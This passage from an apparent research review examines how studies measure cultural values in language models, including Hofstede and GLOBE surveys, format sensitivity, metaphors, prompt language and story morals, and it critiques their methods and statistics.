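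The constant makes even this comparison doubtful. The researchers set it so that the midpoint between the highest and lowest scores in their study was 50. The lowest score for success, 15, came from the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 when playing an American. Leaving out those answers would lower every other success score by about six points, and GPT-5 would then be closer to the United States than to China. *LLMs and Cultural Values* avoids absolute scores because Hofstede's own constants are unpublished. It instead correlates the models' standardised answers with people's.

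Repeating the measurement also gives different numbers. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) tested many of the same models as in their DeepSeek study, but with 50 answers per question instead of 20 and a different set of countries. GPT-4.1's distance from the United States was 155 in the DeepSeek study and 108 in this one. DeepSeek-V3 went from closest of six models to the United States, at 69, to third closest of eight, at 97.

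Other researchers place models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which has one axis from traditional to secular values and another from survival to self-expression. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a country's position comes from ten indicators in the World Values Survey, including happiness, trust, the importance of God, national pride and attitudes to abortion. The indicator closest to leadership is "respect for authority", and none is about wisdom or success. A model can therefore be placed next to Sweden without answering any questions about what a successful life is.

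### LLM-GLOBE

*LLM-GLOBE* (Karinshak, Hu and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing ideas of leadership, because it gave models questions from the GLOBE surveys of managers. It used GLOBE's nine dimensions of culture and left out the list of attributes that help or hinder a leader. The results can show how far a model's answers favour rewarding performance or accepting hierarchy, but not how it would describe an outstanding leader.

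The study covered four American models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude and Gemini) and four Chinese ones (Ernie 3.5, Ernie 4.0, GLM-4 and Qwen-14B). The closed part had 75 items. Each item was presented with the model in the role of an entry-level employee, middle manager or executive in each of 163 kinds of company, which made 36,675 prompts. For one item, the model rates its agreement, from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree), with the statement that the organisation stresses orderliness and consistency, even at the expense of experimentation and innovation. Unlike a human manager, the model can't base its rating on experience of working at the company.

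The open part had 900 questions that each called for a decision and a short reason. One question was whether to base bonuses on merit or give everyone in the same role the same amount. Four language models scored each answer from 1 to 7. The table compares some of the results with GLOBE's 2004 survey of people.

| Dimension | Americans | US models, closed | US models, open | Chinese people | Chinese models, closed | Chinese models, open |
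|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance orientation | 6.14 | 2.35 | 4.53 | 5.67 | 4.36 | 4.37 |
| Assertiveness | 4.32 | 3.39 | 4.29 | 5.44 | 4.93 | 3.94 |
| Loyalty to family and organisation | 5.77 | 3.28 | 4.51 | 5.09 | 4.65 | 5.10 |
| Power distance | 2.85 | 3.41 | 2.45 | 3.10 | 4.70 | 2.53 |
| Gender equality | 5.06 | 3.77 | 6.83 | 3.68 | 4.23 | 6.23 |
| Kindness and fairness | 5.53 | 2.97 | 6.29 | 5.32 | 4.24 | 5.27 |

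Karinshak and colleagues don't believe that American models are almost hostile to good performance and kindness, although the models' scores on closed questions make them look that way. They think that models favour different parts of the rating scale whatever the question is. GLM-4's high ratings on nearly everything support this explanation.

A simpler explanation for the American models' scores may be that some answers were not reversed before scoring. On the sample item, 1 means strong agreement, but in the results, 1 means a low score on the dimension. Answers to such items must therefore be reversed, yet Karinshak and colleagues write that a numerical answer needed no further steps to score. Reversing the American models' averages by subtracting them from 8 brings seven of the nine closer to the survey of Americans, and performance orientation becomes 5.66. This is a good reason not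 to rely on the closed results, though it doesn't prove that there was a mistake.

Karinshak and colleagues prefer the open results, where models from the same country resembled each other more. In these results, American and Chinese models differed significantly on seven of the nine dimensions. But the scoring is questionable. The four-model jury's scores came almost entirely from GPT-4 and Claude, because a formula fitted to 144 human ratings gave the two Chinese models on the jury almost no weight. The formula also took 0.37 points off every answer in Chinese, whatever the dimension. American models scored 0.17 higher on performance orientation and 0.35 higher on assertiveness, both less than this deduction. The result for loyalty to family and organisation is more reliable, because Chinese models scored 0.59 higher despite the deduction.

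A difference can also appear in the answers to a single question. One question was whether a professor should give a bonus point to each student who submits a course evaluation or to the whole class if enough students do. All four American models chose to reward individuals, while three of the four Chinese models chose the class. Qwen would give the point to everyone if 75% of the class took part, and otherwise only to those who did.

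### Prompt language and cultural prompting

Naming a country usually brings a model closer to that country's survey answers than translating the prompt does. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, the six models' combined distance from China's answers was 1,350 when the prompt was in English and named no country. It fell to 1,145 when the same prompt was in Chinese, and to 948 when an English prompt told the model that it was an average person from China. Giving that instruction in Chinese produced a distance of 1,059, worse than giving it in English. *LLMs and Cultural Values* also found that combining translation with naming the culture was no better than naming the culture in English.

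Neither method removed the models' defaults. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, all ten models gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on a few, such as social tolerance. Whatever the prompt, their answers leaned towards those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Luther and Brown found that five of eight models were closest to the United States when the prompt named no country, but the only other options were China, France, India, Iran and Japan. Both results may reflect a tendency towards rich, fairly liberal countries in general rather than the United States in particular. That doesn't explain why Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 were closest to Iran.

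Cultural prompting brought seven of Luther and Brown's eight models closer to the six countries overall. Mistral Large improved most, largely because it started furthest away. DeepSeek-V3.1 came next, and its combined distance fell 24%, from 1,037 to 792. (Luther and Brown give 31%, which is the change as a share of the final distance.) Llama's distance grew by 27%. The models did worst with France. When told to answer as French people, all eight came closer to Hofstede's scores for the United States than to those for France.

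Some models also exaggerated cultural differences. GPT-5's score for individualism fell from 85 to −6 when an English prompt described it as Chinese, well below China's own score of 20. A few of the written answers in *LLMs and Cultural Values* were caricatures. Gemini, answering as a Dutch person, wrote of dreaming of leading bicycle tours past windmills and cheese factories, and Llama, as a Russian, began several answers with "Comrade".

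The effect on achievement and success was particularly weak. Japan scores very high on this dimension, but Luther and Brown report that the models scored low on it and that their scores did not change when they were told to answer as Japanese people. A user in Osaka who mentions her country may get advice that is more Japanese in other ways but no different on promotion and recognition.

Newer models may be better at this. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an earlier experiment by Tao and colleagues found cultural prompting improved the match for 71% to 81% of countries in the later GPT versions of the time. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tested four newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 40 countries. The models were good at placing a country where its latest survey did, but unreliable about how its values had changed. This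 may be because they had partly learned published survey results, which describe where countries stand far more often than how a particular country changed direction.

### Whether models share their home country's values

Studies disagree about whether Chinese models answer as people in China do. Both of Luther and Brown's studies found that DeepSeek's models gave answers close to those from the United States and far from those from China. In one case, telling DeepSeek-V3 in Chinese that it was an average person from China moved its answers slightly further from China's and nearly halved their distance from those of the United States.

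Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) came to the opposite conclusion in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*. They took 281 statements from the debating website Kialo, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned", and asked models to weigh the arguments and then agree or disagree. Language models had labelled what agreeing with each statement implies on Hofstede's dimensions, and people checked a sample of the labels. On all six dimensions, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, answering in English, differed from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5, answering in Chinese, in the same direction as Americans differ from Chinese people. The American models generally supported a ban on unpaid internships, for example, and the Chinese ones did not.

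This comparison includes only statements on which the two groups disagreed, so it shows the direction of their disagreements but not how often they disagreed. When all the relevant statements are included, the difference between the groups is small. On all six dimensions, the two American models' scores are further from each other than the American average is from the Chinese average. DeepSeek again fits China poorly, with low acceptance of hierarchy and the highest indulgence of the four, while Qwen fits well. The studies therefore largely agree about DeepSeek. Claims about "Chinese models" based on only two of them depend heavily on which two were tested.

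Negru and colleagues found few significant effects of language. They also point out that DeepSeek and Qwen may reflect different sides of China, one socialist and egalitarian and the other Confucian. That explanation is possible but hard to test, because it would fit whether a Chinese model scored high or low on hierarchy.

The models' scores for achievement and success are hard to interpret because Hofstede's dimension also covers gender roles and competition more generally. For instance, agreeing that prisons should focus on rehabilitation lowers a model's score. A model could value achievement highly and still score low because it favours lenient prisons and equal pay.

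### Answers that change with the format

The most serious objection to these studies is that the answers may depend on how researchers present the questions. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave 180 survey questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They varied only the order of the options, from most to least important or the reverse, and whether the model replied with a number or with words, and every model's answers changed significantly.

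Khan and colleagues compared the changes caused by format with the spread between people in 15 countries. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, or about a third of a step on a four-point question. The changes caused by format were often larger than this. They were probably also larger than reported, because the formula halves the difference between two formats when each has the same number of answers. A researcher who lists "very important" first could therefore reach a different conclusion about a model's culture from one who lists it last.

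Hofstede's formula magnifies small changes like these. If three of 20 simulated respondents rate recognition one step more important, the score for achievement and success rises by 5.25 points, more than the difference between the United States and China.

Khan and colleagues also found that a model's closeness to a culture on some dimensions poorly predicted its closeness on others. Even carefully optimised prompts failed to make models answer consistently as members of a culture. They also revisited work by Mazeika and colleagues, who had made models choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States and saving ten in Nigeria. The main findings did not hold once indifference was an available answer, so forcing a choice can create a preference where there was none.

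Text unrelated to the questions can also change a model's answers. In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 questionnaires after short conversations about chess, grammar, poetry, history or jokes. The topic significantly changed scores on all ten personal values and all six of Hofstede's dimensions. A conversation about jokes produced more indulgent answers than one about grammar. Putting the questions inside computer code also changed every score, and C++ code lowered benevolence. Kovač and colleagues conclude that a model can produce many perspectives depending on the context, rather than having one set of values as a person does.

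This was an early model, and the tests give stronger evidence that the changes were real than of how large they were. The result still complicates any attempt to measure "the model's values", because every prompt supplies some context, including a bare questionnaire, which is an unusual one.

#### Averaging and open answers

One remedy is to ask each question in several formats and average the answers. This works well against a simple bias toward one position on the list. If a model tends to choose the first option, for example, reversing the order in half the prompts will largely cancel the bias. Repeating an identical prompt helps much less. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which increasing the number of runs from one to 20 raised a measure of reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365. A study can therefore collect hundreds of thousands of answers and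 still have results that depend on one choice of wording.

Didenko and colleagues also suggest relying more on how models rank against each other than on their absolute scores. They gave 20 models short scenarios with two defensible options and varied the role, the topic, the language and the randomness of the answers. Scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the models stayed in much the same order. This supports comparisons between models, but it is less useful for judging whether a model's view of authority is closer to Nigeria's or Norway's, because a ranking of models doesn't include people from either country. Every scenario also had two options, so the test doesn't directly address Khan and colleagues' finding about answer formats.

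Open-ended questions don't give the model a list of options. Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, found that models matched human survey data better when they did not have to pick an option. They also confirmed that reordering the options changes the answers. But open answers are again hard to score, as the LLM-GLOBE jury shows, and models often decline to take a side. Didenko and colleagues mention a spot check in which five of six free answers from GPT-4 were balanced between the two options.

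Closed and open answers may not measure the same thing. In one experiment that Didenko and colleagues describe, the values a model expressed on a questionnaire and those it expressed in free-text responses to situations had a median correlation of 0.04 across 14 models. If that is typical, a rating is a poor guide to what a model will say when someone asks for advice, and researchers interested in advice should test it directly.

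### Differences within countries

Comparing a model with a country treats the country's people as interchangeable. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, instead compared models with individuals, using the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They put 47 questions on values and opinions to ten recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4, 20 times each and always in English. A person's match with a model on one question is

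$$A=1-\frac{|a_{\text{person}}-a_{\text{model}}|}{R}$$

where *a* is the answer and *R* is the number of options. On a five-point question, identical answers score 1 and opposite extremes score 0.2.

People with more education, higher incomes and fewer money worries matched the models better. Protestants scored 0.051 higher than Muslims on average, and people who felt most comfortable with their household income scored 0.039 higher than those who felt least comfortable. The largest difference between countries was between Sweden and Bulgaria, with Sweden scoring 0.090 higher. These differences are all small on a scale from 0 to 1, but they show that within Europe too, models are closer to better-off people and richer countries.

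A person's country explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in how closely their answers matched a model's. Fifteen personal characteristics, such as education, occupation and religion, together explained about as much or somewhat less. Country and characteristics combined explained between 28% and 43%. More than half of the variation was therefore between people who are alike on all these measures, so a model described as "close to Sweden" will still be far from many Swedes. Nationality still matters, since the differences between countries remained when Wightman and colleagues adjusted for the make-up of their populations.

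For most models, country mattered less on a set of 21 questions about personal values that draws on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. Achievement is one of the values in that theory, so these questions are closer to "success" than the survey's questions on politics and social issues. National labels may therefore be least useful for the kind of value this report covers.

The measure also favours models that answer near the middle of the scale. A model that always chooses 3 on a five-point question cannot score below 0.6 with anyone. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average match, 0.745, and tended to answer near the middle. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found a similar problem when comparing countries. Models' answers for every country bunched near the middle of most dimensions, so a country with moderate scores looks well represented even if the model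 has learned nothing about it.

### What a rating leaves out

Even if the answers were stable, the translations exact and the human sample ideal, the ratings would show only how much a model's answers favour achievement, not what the model treats as an achievement. One of Hofstede's questions asks how important it would be, in an ideal job, "to get recognition for good performance". Two models might both answer 2, very important. Asked to describe a good year at work, the first might write about a saleswoman who beats her targets and collects an award with her name on it. The second might write about a nurse whose ward ran smoothly all winter, and whose manager thanked the whole team and mentioned it to the nurse's father. The two ratings are the same, but the descriptions differ on what deserves recognition, who should give it and who should share in it.

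The questionnaire records no difference between them. If two models told the same story about the saleswoman but one answered 1 and the other 3, it would record a difference. People's ratings have the same limitation, since two students who both give security an 8 may mean different things by it, but a researcher can at least ask the students what they had in mind.

Open questions come closer to showing what a model means by a value term, if someone reads the answers as well as the scores. LLM-GLOBE asked models what they would do if they had just joined a company and, in a meeting, noticed a problem in a senior leader's plan. GPT-4 and Ernie 4.0 both answered that they would raise it tactfully, which counts as low power distance. GPT-4 would consider a private conversation and would show that it was there to learn. Ernie drafted an opening line that addresses the senior person as "Leader"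 and presents the objection as a request for advice, and explained that this gives the leader face.

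## What models write about value terms

When a model writes a metaphor, a recommendation or the moral of a story about a value term such as wisdom, it has to include details that a rating leaves out. Its writing can therefore show which idea of wisdom it produces most readily, though it is harder to tell whether that idea belongs to a particular culture.

### Metaphors for time, death and success

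Chang and colleagues compared 600 metaphors, all from one model, Gemini 3 Flash. When they named a country in the prompt, they asked for a "culturally grounded" metaphor and told the model to avoid tourist clichés and shallow stereotypes. They required all answers to be in English.

To measure how much the 20 metaphors for a concept varied within each country and in the default, the researchers averaged the cosine distances between all 190 pairs of embeddings:

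$$D=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(u_i,u_j)\bigr),\qquad n=20$$

A score of 0 would mean that all 20 embeddings point the same way. The bottom row of the table averages the published scores.

| Concept | Default | United States | Brazil | China | India | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.215 | 0.145 | 0.169 | 0.203 | 0.135 | 0.180 |
| Death | 0.191 | 0.133 | 0.145 | 0.076 | 0.066 | 0.210 |
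| Success | 0.225 | 0.186 | 0.166 | 0.150 | 0.221 | 0.092 |
| Family | 0.171 | 0.118 | 0.134 | 0.132 | 0.115 | 0.110 |
| Freedom | 0.228 | 0.114 | 0.193 | 0.141 | 0.163 | 0.151 |
| Average | 0.206 | 0.139 | 0.161 | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.149 |

Naming a country usually made Gemini's metaphors more alike. The metaphors written with no country named were the most varied for every concept except death. Chang and colleagues write that the American metaphors were fairly diverse for most concepts, but the average diversity of the American metaphors is the lowest in the table, about level with China's and India's. The American metaphors for freedom were more uniform than any other country's.

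The lowest score is for death in India, where 17 of the 20 metaphors used the same image from Advaita Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy: a clay pot shatters, and the air inside it merges with the sky. Most of the metaphors for death in China described a fallen leaf returning to its roots, an old Chinese idiom. Chang and colleagues conclude that language models often behave as "cultural translators" that give a dominant framework a local appearance. But these two images are authentically Indian and Chinese, which suggests a different fault, that Gemini repeats one local image too often. Many Indians, including most Muslims and Christians, would presumably think of something other than the clay pot.

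For success, the Japanese metaphors were the most uniform, while the Indian ones included stepwells, hand-loomed textiles and a musician's training in ragas. Whether these express different ideas of success depends on the point of each comparison. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) use the critic I. A. Richards's terms to distinguish a metaphor's vehicle, the thing it compares its subject to, from its ground, what the comparison asserts. A stepwell, a loom and raga practice are different vehicles, but they could all have the same ground, for instance that success takes years of patient work. An embedding of the whole sentence mixes vehicle and ground, so a high diversity score may reflect differences in vehicle more than differences in ground.

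### Whether the default is American

Chang and colleagues used a randomisation test to judge whether the centre of the default group was significantly nearer to the American centre than to another country's. Such a test usually shuffles the labels on two countries' metaphors many times and counts how often the shuffled labels produce a difference as large as the real one. The table gives all the significant results.

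| Concept | Default nearer the United States than | Default nearer this country than the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Time | India (p < 0.01), Brazil (p < 0.001) | – |
| Death | China, India, Brazil (all p < 0.001) | – |
| Success | – | Japan (p < 0.05) |
| Family | – | – |
| Freedom | India (p < 0.05) | Brazil (p < 0.05) |

Chang and colleagues call this "Western defaultism", though they also say that the default does not consistently favour one culture. The second description fits the table better. Each of the twenty comparisons was tested one-sided at the 5% level and could have been significant in either direction, so about two would be significant by chance if there were no real differences. The results for success and freedom are significant only at the 5% level. Four results, Brazil for time and all three countries for death, would remain significant after a strict correction for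 the number of tests. The results for death are not independent of each other, because they all use the same 20 default metaphors and the same 20 American ones.

Comparing centres also tends to make uniform groups look more distant. The average of twenty varied metaphors is a blur, and two blurs on the same subject are often close together, whereas a group that is nearly all clay pots has its centre at the clay pot. If *s* is the average similarity between the metaphors in groups A and B, and all the embeddings have length 1, the similarity between the two centres is

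$$\cos(c_A,c_B)=\frac{s}{\sqrt{(1-0.95D_A)(1-0.95D_B)}}$$

If the default metaphors for death were equally similar to the American and Indian ones (*s* = 0.75 for both), the published diversity scores would still give a distance between centres of 0.11 for the United States and 0.14 for India. This difference in diversity may explain some of the result for death in India and China. It cannot explain the result for Brazil, whose metaphors for death are about as varied as the American ones. It also makes the success result more interesting, because the Japanese group was the most uniform and still came out nearer the default.

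The word "Western" is broader than the test supports, because the test included no European country. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) made a similar comparison with systems that rewrite users' requests before generating images. In all three systems, the rewritten requests for the United States were closest to those that named no country, followed by those for the United Kingdom. Finland, with the Finnish language, was furthest away, slightly further than countries in the Middle East and North Africa. This default looks more English-speaking than Western. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) also reports that models default overwhelmingly to Anglophone cultures.

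Chang and colleagues required English so that translation would not affect the distances, but this may have favoured the United States. A metaphor about India tends to contain words such as "stepwell" and "raga" that rarely appear in other English sentences, while one about America can use the ordinary vocabulary of the default metaphors. Some of the measured distance could come from these words alone.

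The metaphors for time show why the lack of human answers matters. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. On a two-dimensional plot, the answers formed a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 models, 80.5% of the 750 answers mentioned a river and 13.6% a weaver. The river image has both Western and Chinese precedents, so its frequency alone doesn't show a Western bias. It goes back to Heraclitus, and in the *Analects*, Confucius stands by a stream and remarks that things pass away like this, day and night. If most people in Ohio and Osaka would also write about a river, the models summarize both fairly.

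Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. They did find another baseline, a typical similarity of about 0.7 between answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, because such answers share a topic, length and style. The similarities within Chang's groups run from 0.77 to 0.93. These come from another embedding model, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, but a baseline of this kind is needed to tell how much of the uniformity is in the ideas.

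### The same question in English and Chinese

Lu, Song and Zhang changed the language of the prompt instead of naming a country. They gave each task to GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5 a hundred times in English and a hundred times in Chinese, starting afresh each time (Dolan, 2026, *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*). The first two tasks in the table concern social orientation, and the others concern thinking style.

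| Task | Answers in Chinese, compared with English |
|---|---|
| Rate statements about loyalty to a group | More group-minded |
| Choose overlapping circles to represent a person and, say, their family | More overlap |
| Decide whether personality or circumstances explain someone's behaviour | More weight on circumstances |
| Judge a valid argument with an absurd conclusion, such as that cigarettes are healthy because they are made of plants | More often rejected as illogical |
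| Estimate the chance that two fighting kindergarteners will become lovers as adults | Higher |

The slogan test comes closest to testing a value term. According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*, GPT favoured "Your future, your peace of mind" for an insurance company when the researchers wrote in English, and "Your family's future, your promise" when they wrote in Chinese. This could reflect two ideas of security, one centred on the individual and one on the family. But a request in Chinese also suggests Chinese customers, and a human advertising consultant might make the same switch without changing her own idea of security. The researchers wrote both slogans, so the test also doesn't show what GPT would have written.

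Zhang and Lu told Dolan that the effects are "medium to large by behavioral science standards". The usual standard is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers, with 0.5 counting as medium and 0.8 as large. In human studies the spread reflects how much individuals differ, but for a single model it reflects only how much repeated answers differ, which may be very little. For example, in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 how often they would ideally feel calm and similar emotions. The average was 4.93 in English and 4.72 in Chinese, a difference of about a fifth of a point on a scale that ends at 5, but *d* is 0.92, which counts as large.

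The problem may be worse in the original study. Sun and Wang report that Lu and colleagues set the temperature to 0, the least random setting, and that most tasks had between 4 and 12 items. Running the same four questions a hundred times gives much better evidence of how a model answers those questions than of how it thinks in Chinese.

Sun and Wang's own test, which found almost no overall effect of language, also has weaknesses. They present their first experiment as a replication of the scales on individuals and groups, but their sample item asks how likely two quarrelling people are to get on better in time, which is closer to the kindergarten question than to group loyalty. According to their summary, the experiment on explaining behaviour told models to answer as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. Lu and colleagues had found that such an instruction makes English answers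 resemble Chinese ones, so it could have hidden an effect of language. In the picture task with circles, which stayed closest to the original, ERNIE's answers did change with the language. The null results are therefore more convincing for logic puzzles than for social orientation, the part most relevant to success.

Hu and colleagues' results only partly matched research on people. Chinese prompts produced slightly more weight on collective causes of behaviour (3.05 against 2.93) and slightly less on individual ones (4.68 against 4.74), as that research would predict. The prompt language had no effect on whether models sorted objects by relationship or by category. The study also asked image generators to draw a situation in which a person had achieved an important goal. Earlier research had found that Americans favour excitement in such pictures and East Asians favour calm. Comparing the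 developers gave the same pattern, with 113 excited images and 2 calm ones from OpenAI's DALL-E 3, and 79 and 41 from Baidu's iRAG-1.0. Comparing the prompt languages gave the opposite pattern, with more excited images in Chinese (105 against 87) and fewer calm ones (12 against 31).

When the researchers asked the models to describe their ideal state in free text, ERNIE used more excited words and more calm words than GPT-4o. English prompts likewise produced more of both than Chinese prompts did. This pattern suggests that some answers simply contain more emotional language, which could look like a cultural preference if only one kind of word were counted.

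Language can also affect a recommendation more than the judgement behind it. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, ChatGPT-4o rated a friend's depression at 68.2 when the key message was in English and 66.7 when it was in Chinese. The likelihood that it would recommend a therapist differed more, at 81.2 in English and 72.3 in Chinese.

Models give different advice when they answer in another language than when they answer in English as a native speaker of that language. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, put 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family to eight models in 13 languages. The models answered either in a language such as Korean, later translated into English, or in English as a "native Korean speaker". The persona answers used more words of support and friendliness but were less concrete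 and paid less attention to the other person's feelings. When the models had to choose an action, they also chose confrontation more often as personas. Chang's metaphors for India and Japan came from English prompts, so they may be a poor guide to what Gemini would write about success in Hindi or Japanese.

### The moral of the story

In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) had people and models write morals for the same stories. They took Wikipedia plot summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries, and machine-translated them so that each was available in all 14 languages. Three fluent speakers read each of the 196 texts and wrote down the story's moral, which gave 588 human morals. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and five smaller models then wrote one moral for each text.

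The table shows how similar two morals for the same story were on average.

| Pair of morals | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Two people, same language | 0.43 |
| Two people, different languages | 0.42 |
| A person and GPT-4o, same language | 0.47 |
| A person and Gemini, same language | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o in two different languages | 0.68 |
| Gemini in two different languages | 0.57 |

A model's moral was slightly more similar to a person's (0.47) than two people's morals were to each other (0.43). Wu and Piper suggest that the two large models come close to the centre of the range of human answers. A sentence at the centre would be more similar to each person's moral than those morals are to each other. If two people's morals have a similarity of 0.43, each has a similarity of about √0.43, or 0.66, to the average of a large group. The models' 0.47 is only a little of the way from 0.43 to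 0.66, though perhaps no real sentence could get much higher.

Wu and Piper interpret the models' high similarity across languages as a loss of cultural variation, but the human figures make this doubtful. Two people who read the story in different languages agreed almost as much as two who read it in the same language, so nearly all the variation this measure detects is between individuals. GPT-4o lacks that variation. But its score of 0.68 doesn't show whether it also fails to reflect differences between cultures, because a model that always wrote much the same moral would score highly either way. Testing this would require comparing the morals GPT-4o writes in different languages with several it writes in the same language, and Wu and Piper collected only one per text.

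#### Which values appear

Wu and Piper also had language models label the morals with the ten basic values in Schwartz's theory. A moral could have several labels or none. For some of the values, the table gives the percentage of morals that GPT-4o labelled with each one.

| Value | Gemini's morals | GPT-4o's morals | People's morals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Power | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
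| Pleasure | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| Benevolence | 26.5 | 33.2 | 12.9 |
| Self-direction | 33.2 | 42.9 | 16.2 |
| Security | 24.0 | 44.9 | 17.3 |

Much of the difference arises because models express more values per sentence. GPT-4o's morals received 1.7 labels on average, Gemini's 1.2 and people's 0.8. Of the human morals, 35.9% received no label, compared with 2.6% of the models'. One English-speaking reader wrote "Trust your gut, you may be right", which is advice that is hard to match to a basic value.

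Wu and Piper conclude that models over-represent common values and under-represent rarer ones, including power, pleasure and achievement. The under-representation holds whichever model does the labelling only for power and pleasure. Gemini's morals mentioned achievement slightly more often than people's did, and when Gemini did the labelling, both models' morals mentioned it more often than people's (17.3% against 14.3%). Achievement is the value closest to success, so the study gives no good reason to think that models leave success out of the morals they draw.

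The instructions may also have influenced the results. Wu and Piper told the models to imagine that they had grown up in the country and to write a moral reflecting values that are "important and widely accepted in your culture". They asked people only for the story's central lesson. People given the same instructions as the models might also have written more about security and kindness, and less about power.

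#### One word, several ideas of justice

The Dutch novel in the set is a detective story, and one of its themes is whether an officer may break the rules to protect people. When the morals are translated into English, 13 of GPT-4o's 14 for this novel mention justice (Wu and Piper count 12), as do 7 of Gemini's. In a sample of 14 human morals, one for each language, only the Dutch one mentions justice. Several of the people who wrote the others concluded that even an experienced detective can make mistakes.

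But GPT-4o's morals express different ideas of justice. The Arabic moral is that justice must always be pursued by fair and legal means. The Swedish moral is that it may require "taking the law into one's own hands when the system fails". The Korean moral is that justice prevails in the end and wrongdoers are punished. In Rawls's terms, these morals share the concept of justice but express different conceptions of it, and the Arabic and Swedish conceptions conflict. The shared word raises a similarity score, which can easily fail to reflect the conflict. There is only one moral per language, so the conflict may not reflect Swedish and Arab culture and could just as well disappear if GPT-4o answered again.

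#### What readers preferred

Wu and Piper then had readers in the same 14 language groups make 2,100 choices between pairs of morals for five of the stories. Readers strongly preferred morals that someone had written for the story in question, and slightly preferred those from their own language group. They also preferred GPT-4o's morals to the human ones in every kind of comparison.

Polished wording may explain much of this. For the Dutch story, an Italian reader wrote, "Errors can lead to significant outcomes." GPT-4o's Italian moral was "Justice may require unconventional actions, but the truth always prevails in the end", which sounds much more like a moral. Another Italian reader could prefer it for that reason without thinking it captures an Italian view of justice. Wu and Piper also removed about 12% of the human morals for resembling a model's too closely. This may have excluded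 some people who write fluent, conventional morals, although putting these morals back did not change the direction of the similarity results.

### What each design can show about meaning

Metaphors are the best evidence here of cultural narrative because they show which images a model connects with a value term. They are weaker evidence of what the model means by the term, since the same image can be used to make opposite points. "Success is like climbing a mountain" could be meant as praise for the climber's determination or as a warning that there is little room at the top. Researchers could learn more by asking the model to explain each metaphor and grouping the explanations separately from the images. Stories that the model writes from a proverb would show plots as well as images.

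Changing only the language of a prompt is a better way to test whether users get different advice, but it does not show why the advice differs. If a model recommends the family slogan in Chinese, the word for security may have a different meaning in Chinese text, or the meaning may be the same and the recommendation may reflect what usually sells insurance in China. Asking in Chinese about customers in Canada, and in English about customers in China, would help separate these explanations.

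Story morals come closest to conceptual content because everyone is responding to the same events. But Wu and Piper let readers choose the theme, so someone who wrote about mistakes and someone who wrote about justice may agree about both. It would be more direct to ask whether a particular character was successful, and why. For example, a character might turn down a promotion to look after her father, while her brother takes the job and sends money home. If most Hindi and English answers agree on who succeeded but give different reasons, the two groups rank the parts of success differently, much as the supporters in Gallie's example rank speed and spin. If the two groups agree on all the facts but disagree about whether the sister succeeded at all, that would be better evidence that the word means different things in the two languages, provided that people who speak the same language disagree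 about her much less.

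## Where the associations come from in training

Gemini compares death in India to a shattered clay pot 17 times out of 20. It could have learned this from its pre-training text, from the examples and ratings used in post-training, or from both. The source matters to a developer who wants to change such a habit. For example, more Hausa text would help if the model has learned too little about how Hausa speakers talk about success, but it would help much less if the model has already learned this and post-training steers it towards another way of talking.

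Training a large model from scratch on a different mix of languages is expensive, so most of the evidence about pre-training is correlational. Researchers can experiment more easily with post-training and with the internal workings of a finished model, and causal claims about these are generally stronger.

### How much text a language has

About half of all websites are in English, while roughly one in a million is in Hausa, which has some 54 million native speakers. In *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) tested whether such differences affect how well a model reproduces a country's values. They asked GPT-4o 94 questions from the World Values Survey for 21 country-language pairs, prompting it to answer as a citizen of the country. An answer counted as an error if it was at least 50% away from the average human answer. GPT-4o made fewer errors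 in languages with more websites. The share of websites, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 44% of the variance in its error rates, and for 72% with the older GPT-4-turbo.

Kazemi and colleagues note that this correlation doesn't establish a cause. They did not control for national income or for cultural similarity to rich countries. Rich countries have more websites, and models' default answers tend to resemble those of people in rich countries. GPT-4o could therefore do well on Germany by giving its usual answers, however much German text it was trained on.

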